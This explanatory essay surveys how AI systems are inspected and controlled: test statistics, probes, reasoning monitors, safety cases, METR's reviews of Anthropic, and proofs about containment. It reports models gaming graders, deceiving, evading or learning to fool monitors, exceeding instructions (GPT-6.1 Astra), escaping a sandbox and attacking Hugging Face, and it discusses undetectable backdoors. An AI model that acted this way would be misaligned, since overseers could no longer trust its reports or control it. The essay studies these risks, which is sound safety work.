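A model that could break into a computer may never try to, so inspectors also need to know what it tends to do. They write a scenario in which misbehaviour would be useful, for example a programming job that the model can finish quickly only by using a password without permission. They run the scenario many times, and people or other models read the records and count the violations. Then they change one detail at a time, such as what the grader rewards, to find out what the behaviour depends on. Højmark and colleagues used this method to find that o3 had come to side with its grader.

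*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the benchmarks. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Behaviour tests work best when testers can recreate the circumstance that triggers the behaviour, such as a teammate's cheating being accepted. Stix and colleagues recommend designing the tests around the setting in which people will use the model and what could go wrong there. A good score is weak evidence that a model isn't concealing its aims because, as Bostrom argued, a model with hidden aims would also try to score well.

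### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.001, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Statisticians approximate this bound by dividing three by the number of tests.

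If people then give the model ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would fail 1,000 times a day, and it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. To show with the same confidence that the model will fail no more than once a day on average, testers would need about 30 million tests in a row without a failure, which is three days' worth of tasks.

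Whether 10,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on what each one does. People can tolerate 10,000 badly formatted tables, but not 10,000 attacks on hospital computers, and perhaps not even one.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, but many test suites repeat a few scenarios many times. If the 3,000 runs come from 30 scenarios, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the scenario, the runs amount to only 30 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then nearly one scenario in ten. Most real test suites probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, but a large number of runs can still make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

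A more serious problem is that tests may differ from real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve a situation the testers left out, and the model fails at a tenth of those. This also comes to 10,000 failures a day, and the model could pass three million of the original tests without revealing any of them. If testers know nothing about the missing 1%, they have to allow that the model may fail at all of it. The upper bound for all tasks then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or 110,000 failures a day.

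Some users look for requests that make a model misbehave and share the ones that work, so a failure that is very rare in a random sample of requests can become common within days.

Developers may weaken the evidence by accident. If a model fails and they retrain it until it passes the same tests, its clean record is partly a result of the repeated attempts. A version that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If developers try 20 versions with this failure rate, and chance alone decides which pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. They can avoid this by reserving some tests and using them only once.

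Testers can do much better if they know where the dangerous failures will be. Suppose only one task in 1,000 gives the model access to anything it could seriously damage. If testers run all 3,000 tests on tasks of that kind, a clean record limits dangerous failures to about one in a million tasks, or ten a day. Sampling can therefore deal with the heavy-use version of the claim fairly well, provided someone has guessed where to look. It helps much less against a trigger that depends on capability, because a model can pass any number of tests below the triggering level and still fail above it.

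### Looking inside the model

A developer can record everything that happens inside a model as it works. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text the model processes. Researchers can collect activations from honest and deceptive answers, then train a simple program, called a probe, to tell them apart. They can also look for activation patterns that correspond to particular concepts, and strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They need that experiment to learn whether the pattern causes deception or only accompanies it.

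This form of inspection is the most promising against concealment, because a model that behaves perfectly might still carry a recognizable trace of its hidden aim. Inspectors might even find a tendency before anything has triggered it. Good examples to learn from are hard to get, though. Researchers often collect deceptive answers by telling a model to lie, and the activations may look different when a model lies without being told to.

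Inspection results are also hard to use when the behavior being looked for is rare. Suppose a model deceives people in one answer out of 10,000, and a probe catches 99% of the deceptive answers but also flags 1% of the honest ones. In a million answers, the probe would catch 99 of the 100 deceptions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The alarms would still help in deciding which answers to study more closely, but no single alarm would be strong evidence of deception.

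The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is easier to read. As an output, it may omit or misrepresent what is happening in the network, but it can be surprisingly revealing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which models solved a science problem while trying to convince an automated monitor that they were working in another field. Monitors that could read the reasoning were highly effective when the model needed to reason to solve the problem, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading them.

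Training can remove that frankness. The *Progress Report* also describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o, perhaps 25 times its size, after developers trained it directly against that monitor. A company that wants to inspect a model's reasoning should therefore avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks innocent. METR also found that more capable models were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors, so it is unclear whether improvements in models will favor monitoring or evasion.

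### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case begins with a claim about a particular use, for example that a model won't cause a catastrophe while it writes code inside the company. It divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the conditions under which the argument would fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. Two of them are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards are at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if a model has a severe flaw that nobody has found.

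Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has an undiscovered flaw that would affect its behaviour everywhere. Its evidence comes from earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that the evidence about training makes such a flaw only "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose inspectors start with a 20% chance that a model has such a flaw, and each of the four pieces of evidence halves the odds. Together they reduce the chance to about 1.5%. But all four might depend on the same assumption, for instance that such a flaw would have left a sign Anthropic's staff could recognize. In the worst case, they would count as only one piece of evidence, and the chance would still be about 11%.

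A safety case is useful mainly because it gives critics an assumption to challenge. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which is the trigger version of the hidden-weakness claim. A safety case is also well suited to assessing greater reach, because it can combine how often a model fails with what it can access and what would stop it.

A safety argument made before deployment can fail if a safeguard it depends on isn't working. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised one of its earlier ratings for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Even if the argument was sound when Anthropic wrote it, it would have needed regular checks to stay sound.

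Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. He also finds it odd that hacking is not one of the core threats in Anthropic's report. That criticism is fair, since the report came out weeks after models had broken into real companies. It also points to a general weakness of safety cases, which can be rigorous about every danger their writers thought of and still leave out the most important one.

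### Who checks the company's argument

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that a company has overlooked or would rather not find. Such review doesn't address one version of the hidden-weakness claim, though more testers with different ideas tend to find more rare flaws. Its value depends largely on what the reviewers can see. Many have access to a model only through an API, which lets them send requests and read the answers. They can test the model's abilities and behaviour this way, but they can't train a probe, which requires access to its internal activations.

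METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of outside review can vary. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) again saw the passages Anthropic had removed, this time from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the redactions by four criteria. Readers couldn't see the missing evidence, but METR had at least checked whether removing it was reasonable.

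The next review was more critical. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic had relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

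METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. But this evidence had accumulated after the model's release. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published argument was too weak to establish it. With a more dangerous model, evidence gathered after release could have come too late.

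METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and prepared a second version of its review to match, but recommended that people read the original. It also asked for larger surveys with more precise answers, and for evidence that would give earlier warning. The possibility that Anthropic had overlooked became the important one in July, when the company began basing its threshold for automated research on how much faster its models are improving. Anthropic can now cross that threshold while people are still doing much of the work.

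Later in the year, METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report under very different terms. The table compares them with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI.

| Review | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its raw reasoning through an API, and answers to a questionnaire | Withhold approval of METR's text |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal version of its report | Veto or redact the review (it did neither) |
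| Automated research at Anthropic, November | The private report, internal data and interviews with staff | Redact anything non-public, though METR could disclose that it had |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. A veto is better left unused, but even then it could make reviewers more cautious about what they write.

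For the November review, Anthropic gave METR much more information, including training measurements, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list as quoted by Mowshowitz. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models that existed on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a company sets a warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. Crossing it should lead to stronger safeguards while there is still time to add them.

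In this case there may not have been much time left. METR published its review on November 5, about 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. Anthropic's models had recently been gaining about 29 points a year on the company's own capability index, and at that pace they would have gained about nine points in those 16 weeks. Anthropic's redactions also meant that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR wrote in a passage that Brinsa quotes.

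The access has since become a more regular arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions. It argues that evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. However, METR's staff are there by invitation and have no legal right to inspect anything.

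Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody else can repeat the analysis behind METR's November findings, because nobody else is allowed to see the data. A second team with the same access would help, even if the public never saw the data. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted at the time that it had not.

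Lack of time can hinder inspection as much as lack of access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before its release. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious attack they had verified. That may well be true, but because the safeguards changed late, the institute's earlier results applied to a different system from the one OpenAI released.

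### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Inspection can change what a company does. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026 after finding that its Astra models posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had again rejected a slowdown, arguing that its precautions were good enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

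On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. This made its tendency to exceed its instructions more serious, because an agent that seldom needs help can do more damage before anyone notices than one that stops every few minutes to ask a question. Ordinary tests before release were enough to find the flaw, so it was not hidden.

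OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and made the decision, which the Wall Street Journal reported before the company confirmed it. Outsiders largely had to trust OpenAI's account, including its account of how far the model had fallen short. They had more evidence about its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November and which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or it may only have produced a model that does well on tests of this kind. Gray Swan's result is still more reassuring than a similar one from OpenAI would be.

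### When the model is already at work

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it away from customers, but a decision about release doesn't by itself limit how a company uses a model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release. Internal use may be more dangerous than release. Staff can give a model access to source code, training data and large numbers of computers, and a misaligned model could use that access to sabotage safety research or put a flaw into its successor. In its August report, Anthropic judged that its models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

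A model that a company uses internally before release also helps to build the next one. METR estimated that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, three months of internal use before a release produces about as much progress as five months would have without AI. The next model may be well under way by the time a public inspection begins. If inspectors then find a serious flaw, the company can withdraw the model, but it also has to find out what code and data the model produced for its successor.

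METR has responded by assessing companies as well as individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. An assessment scheduled by date can include models that a company never intends to release, which an inspection triggered by a release would miss. However, this one was a pilot, limited to one month and to companies that had agreed to take part.

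OpenAI has also moved some of its inspection earlier. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It now treats unauthorized actions by a model as a risk during internal development as well as at release. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and it monitors everything those models do, including their written reasoning. Anthropic's August report also describes a review before internal deployment.

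These are better points for a check than the day of release, but an early inspection has less evidence. Nobody has used the model much, so testers are unlikely to have found its rarer flaws. Further training may also change the model's behaviour after it has passed, so the company would have to repeat the inspection for each important version. The company would also have to protect itself during training, when the model may already be running programs in a sandbox before testers have a finished version to inspect.

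## Whether people can inspect a system more capable than themselves

Inspecting a model earlier gives people more time to deal with a flaw, provided they can recognize one. Some researchers argue that no inspector can reliably recognize flaws in a sufficiently capable system, however much access and time they have. If these researchers are right, better tests and stronger access rights would only postpone the problem.

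### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.

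The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a harm checker exists and is right about every program.
2. Take any program T and seal it off from the outside world, so that it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a second program that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The second program does harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker's verdict on it also reveals whether T finishes.
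5. T could be any program, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to a single procedure that has to work for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that inspectors care about particular programs. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is easy to predict.

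Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to illustrate the difficulty, but it has since become a good example of the reply that particular cases can still be solved. The problem is to find the longest time a very simple computer with a given number of internal states can run before it halts. No general method works for every number of states, and when they wrote, about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The answer is 47,176,870 steps, and the proof was checked with the proof assistant Coq. It was the first new value in over 40 years, however, so solving a particular case can still take decades of work.

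Alfonseca and colleagues also use a very strict definition of containment, in which the controller must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocked every run it couldn't confirm was harmless would let no harm through, but it wouldn't meet this definition. The theorem therefore rules out a controller that sorts every run correctly, which is a weaker result than the Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, suggests.

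They answer the point about particular programs by arguing that a superintelligence could run any program, so confirming that it is safe would mean confirming that every program is safe. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is true, but companies are moving in the other direction, and today's AI agents routinely write and run new code. A more practical answer is to check the programs one at a time and limit how long each may run.

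### What a checker can confirm

It is easier to prove that a program is unsafe than to prove that it is safe. If a program breaks a rule such as "never perform this operation", a record of the run proves it. No finite record of a run proves that a program will never break the rule, because the next step might. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true. A test of every even number up to 2,000,004 found no such number, but only a proof of the conjecture would show that the program is safe.

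With a time limit, a checker can answer the question by running the program in isolation until time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't do much better than this in the worst case. Finite memory also makes the question answerable in theory, but a program with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Stepping through them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

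Another of Pérez-Acle's results is close to the intuition that nobody can inspect something bigger than themselves. A checker that must give a correct verdict on every program with a certain amount of memory needs roughly that much memory itself. A smaller checker can still avoid all errors if it is allowed to answer "I don't know".

Most programs aren't this hard to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe program among those whose status was known. The hard cases were programs written to defeat a particular checker. This is reassuring about accidental flaws but much less so about the treacherous turn, because a capable system trying to get past an inspector would have a reason to write the kind of program that random sampling almost never produces.

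Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the impossibility argument to systems that modify themselves. Even if inspectors have certified that a system has some property, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system's next change to itself will preserve that property. On this view, using another AI as the inspector does not help, because an AI able to audit a general system must itself be general and therefore needs its own inspector.

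Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. This matters a great deal in practice, because a model's weights stay fixed between training runs, so a company can inspect each new version and reject any it can't clear. But the theorem implies that a certificate for one model guarantees nothing about its successor, which is a serious problem if successors arrive faster than inspectors can check them.

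### Predicting a stronger player

Vernor Vinge encountered the second argument while writing fiction. He tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Chess makes the difficulty clearer. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

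In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a proof by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

At best, the proof applies only to a person thinking unaided. A developer with a copy of a model can run it on a given input and read the answer before anyone acts on it, without becoming any cleverer. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, accordingly limits the chess version to prediction "without machine aid". A copy is less useful when inspectors don't know what inputs the model will receive, or can't tell what effects its answer would have. Yampolskiy also concedes that people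 may be able to predict a superintelligence's behaviour statistically and do better than chance.

You can predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that you missed. Inspectors who see a very capable system do something odd should therefore be slow to dismiss it as a mistake.

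This reply is less reassuring than it first seems. We can predict that Deep Blue will win because we know that its goal is to win. If inspectors don't know an AI's goal, they can infer from its skill only that it will probably achieve that goal, whatever it is.

Some predictions don't depend on the player's aims. A bishop that starts on a white square will stay on white squares, however brilliant the player, because the rules allow nothing else. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly noted that the laws of physics would still exclude some outcomes of the singularity. But while people know the rules of chess completely, they know the rules of their own computer systems only roughly, as OpenAI found when agents left its sandbox in July 2026.

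### From prediction to monitoring

In *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2023) extends the argument from predicting a system's actions to monitoring it for dangerous abilities. By his definition, people can monitor a system well only if they can accurately predict, for every possible input, which advanced capabilities might appear. He argues that this is impossible for advanced AI, for many reasons that vary widely in strength.

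Speed is one difficulty. Vinge imagined a mind locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly, so a guard's one-second reaction would feel to it like more than eleven days. This is a good argument against having people watch a fast system live, but other software can watch at the same speed, and people can require the system to wait for them before it takes important steps.

Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can detect emergent abilities in advance "by definition". A definition can't establish how many of a model's abilities are emergent in this sense. He acknowledges evidence that early forms of some abilities exist in smaller models, and replies that this doesn't help with abilities nobody thought to test. He is right about untested abilities, but the same problem applies to weak models.

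He adds that the only way to learn what some complex processes will do is to run them step by step. But his earlier paper cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, which found that the large-scale behaviour of such processes can be predictable even when the details aren't. Similarly, climate can be predictable when day-to-day weather isn't. It is an open question whether the behaviour inspectors care about is more like the large-scale behaviour or the details.

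His strongest evidence is a mathematical result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. It shows that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it, so that a slight change to any input changes the answer. In one version, nobody without the secret key can feasibly detect the backdoor, even with full access to the classifier's code. So looking inside a model can't reveal every flaw. The result concerns a deliberate attacker and doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such flaws. But models now help to build their successors, and a misaligned model doing that work could be in the attacker's position.

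### Checking without understanding

Even a perfectly recorded system may be too complicated for people to follow. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that AI will become impossible to understand and therefore impossible to control, and that a superintelligence would exploit any gap in an imperfect safeguard. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a safeguard is either "good enough" or not. Leike's answer is sensible, but it leaves open how anyone would know whether a safeguard is good enough.

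AI systems are hard to inspect partly because of how developers build them today. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, contrasts neural networks with nearly every other engineered system, which engineers usually build from parts they can examine separately. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than its task needs and few internal divisions that mean anything to a person. A different design might be easier to inspect, but so far the opaque designs have worked best.

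People can often check an answer without following how anyone found it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. For a number with a thousand digits, finding the factors may be beyond any existing computer, while checking them takes a fraction of a second. Nobody has proved whether every problem with easily checked answers also has answers that are easy to find (the P versus NP question), but in many everyday cases checking is clearly easier than finding.

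Mathematics provided a much more impressive example on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 372 results, including an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, said the Unique Games proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

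The proof checker Lean has nonetheless verified the proof. A Lean proof states the theorem in a formal language and breaks the argument into steps that each follow from fixed logical rules. A comparatively small program then checks every step without needing any insight into the problem. A superintelligence's proof would have to follow the same rules as a student's. This is also a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's endless chain of inspectors, at least for claims that can come with a formal proof, because the checker is far less capable than the system it checks.

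Only some of the 372 results came with a Lean proof. For the others, mathematicians have to read the argument, and an author cleverer than they are can make a mistake that is very hard to spot. Checking an answer is easy when it includes everything the checker needs, but it can be harder than finding the answer when the checker has to rule out a flaw that could be anywhere, as when reviewing a long program that somebody else wrote.

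### Why "safe" is harder to state than a theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about a proof that OpenAI released on October 26, with a Lean version, to refute a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If someone accidentally wrote a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof of almost anything about them, because there are no such numbers.

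Experts had a precise statement of the Unique Games Conjecture to compare with the formal one. They knew the problem well enough that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result amid rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). There is no comparably precise statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe.

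The first difficulty is defining harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the programming language contains an operation called HarmHumans. Pérez-Acle uses a forbidden operation and says it is "not a model of harm". A developer might prove that an agent never deletes a customer's files, only for the agent to overwrite them with blanks. Every addition to the list of forbidden operations leaves others that nobody thought of, and many operations are harmful in one setting and useful in another. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI from designs that are guaranteed to halt, which would make some proofs possible, but it treats defining a function that judges human values as a separate problem.

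A proof about safety, unlike a theorem about whole numbers, would also need a description of the world, because the effects of an AI's actions depend on things like how customers behave and whether a server has a fault. Even a correct proof that Ariane 5's software met its specification would not have saved the rocket, because the specification described the flight incorrectly.

Finally, the proof would have to cover the model itself. Mathematicians can reason about an algorithm when they know the purpose of each step, but training produces a network's billions of weights without any explanation of their purpose. Proving properties of the programs a model writes is much more promising than proving properties of the model.

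### What stays checkable as the gap widens

Formal proofs are the most reliable way to inspect a more capable system, because the work of checking a proof depends on its length and not on its author's intelligence. A company could require an AI to supply each program with a proof that it never opens a network connection, and refuse to run any program without one. However, the company would also reject many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this effect for a much cruder rule, which admits only systems that contain no forbidden operation. Among all possible tiny systems with three states, the rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones, but with five states it admitted only 47.3%.

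People can also choose requirements that are easier to confirm. If a system must call the approval system before sending its first message, people can confirm from the record that it complied as soon as it makes the call, whereas they can't confirm by watching that it never sends a dangerous message. Pérez-Acle recommends rules of the first kind wherever possible. People can check them however capable the system is, as long as it can't tamper with the record, but the rules don't guarantee that the person who gives approval will understand the message.

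Limits set by a system's surroundings, such as which computers it can reach or how long it may run, also don't depend on its intelligence as long as they work. A more capable system is more likely to find a flawed limit, so people have to check these limits more carefully as capability rises, even though the limits themselves stay the same.

A system's aims are the hardest thing to check, and they matter most if it may be concealing something. Nobody can ask for a proof that a model isn't waiting for a better opportunity, because no one has agreed on a formal statement of that claim. Work without a definite right answer, such as a research plan or policy advice, also becomes harder to judge. When reviewers are less capable than the model, their scores increasingly measure how convincing its answers are, and a model that has learned to please its graders will be good at sounding convincing.

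## Controls that would have to be in place beforehand

Every control takes time to set up, so the faster AI progresses, the earlier people have to start. Suppose models would take 12 months to get from one capability threshold to the next at the pace of progress before AI did much AI research. At four times that pace, they would take three months. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks in 2026. An inspection of that length, begun when a model reached the first threshold, would leave about two weeks to act on the results before the second.

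More generally, suppose a control takes L months to build and progress is m times as fast as it used to be. Work on the control then has to start while the danger is still L × m months away at the old pace. The table applies this to four real cases.

| Control | Time taken | Old-pace progress meanwhile, at twice the pace | At four times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government access before a release | 30 days | 2 months | 4 months |
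| METR's work at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months | 10 months |
| New START treaty | 21 months | 3.5 years | 7 years |
| EU AI Act | 5 years 3 months | 10.5 years | 21 years |

The New START figure runs from the first full round of talks on the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia in 2009 until the treaty took effect in 2011. The European figure runs from the first draft of the law in 2021 to August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the law's rules for the most capable models. METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly twice the old pace, while four times is only an assumption.

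A law or treaty drafted only after a dangerous ability appears will therefore come years too late. Work on slow controls has to start at a much earlier warning sign, which may not exist. Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If a control takes a year to build and was needed by that August, work on it had to begin in August 2025, when Claude's share would have been close to zero.

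An earlier trigger also means more false alarms. The best way to avoid this is to do the slow work in advance, so that only the quick steps have to wait for the warning. A legislature can pass a law whose strictest rules take effect only when a specified measure reaches a set level, and governments can agree on how to inspect data centres before they agree on any limits.

### Company thresholds for automated research

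A company can react faster than a government because it sees its own models first. It can set a capability threshold for automated AI research and promise not to pass it without stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the pace it had before AI contributed much. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest threshold at fully automated AI research. One of its two signs of this was producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

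That sign comes very late. If progress is five times as fast as before, three months spent confirming it will bring as much progress as 15 months did at the old pace. OpenAI's other sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, could appear sooner but is harder to measure. Anthropic's threshold is lower and gives more warning, but people already disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

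In the best case, a threshold of this kind stops a dangerous model while it is still in internal use, which few laws do. But a threshold at Anthropic does not restrain a company without one, and companies differ greatly in how seriously they take such policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The ranking is open to dispute, and Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes this approach.

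The main objection is that the company sets the threshold, measures its own progress against it, and can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Outside reviewers can expose a bad measurement, as METR has done, but they can't make the company keep the rule.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

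His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

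Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is a sensible use of the time, but it assumes that the flaws of present models resemble those of later ones. People who expect a trigger at some higher level of capability doubt that assumption.

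It would also take a bigger slowdown than the word "pacing" suggests. If the dangerous level is a year away at the present pace, companies have to halve their pace to gain one year and cut it to a third to gain two. If it is six months away, the short end of Amodei's range, they have to cut their pace to a third to gain one year and to a fifth to gain two. If Anthropic halved its pace, it would only return to roughly its speed before October 2025.

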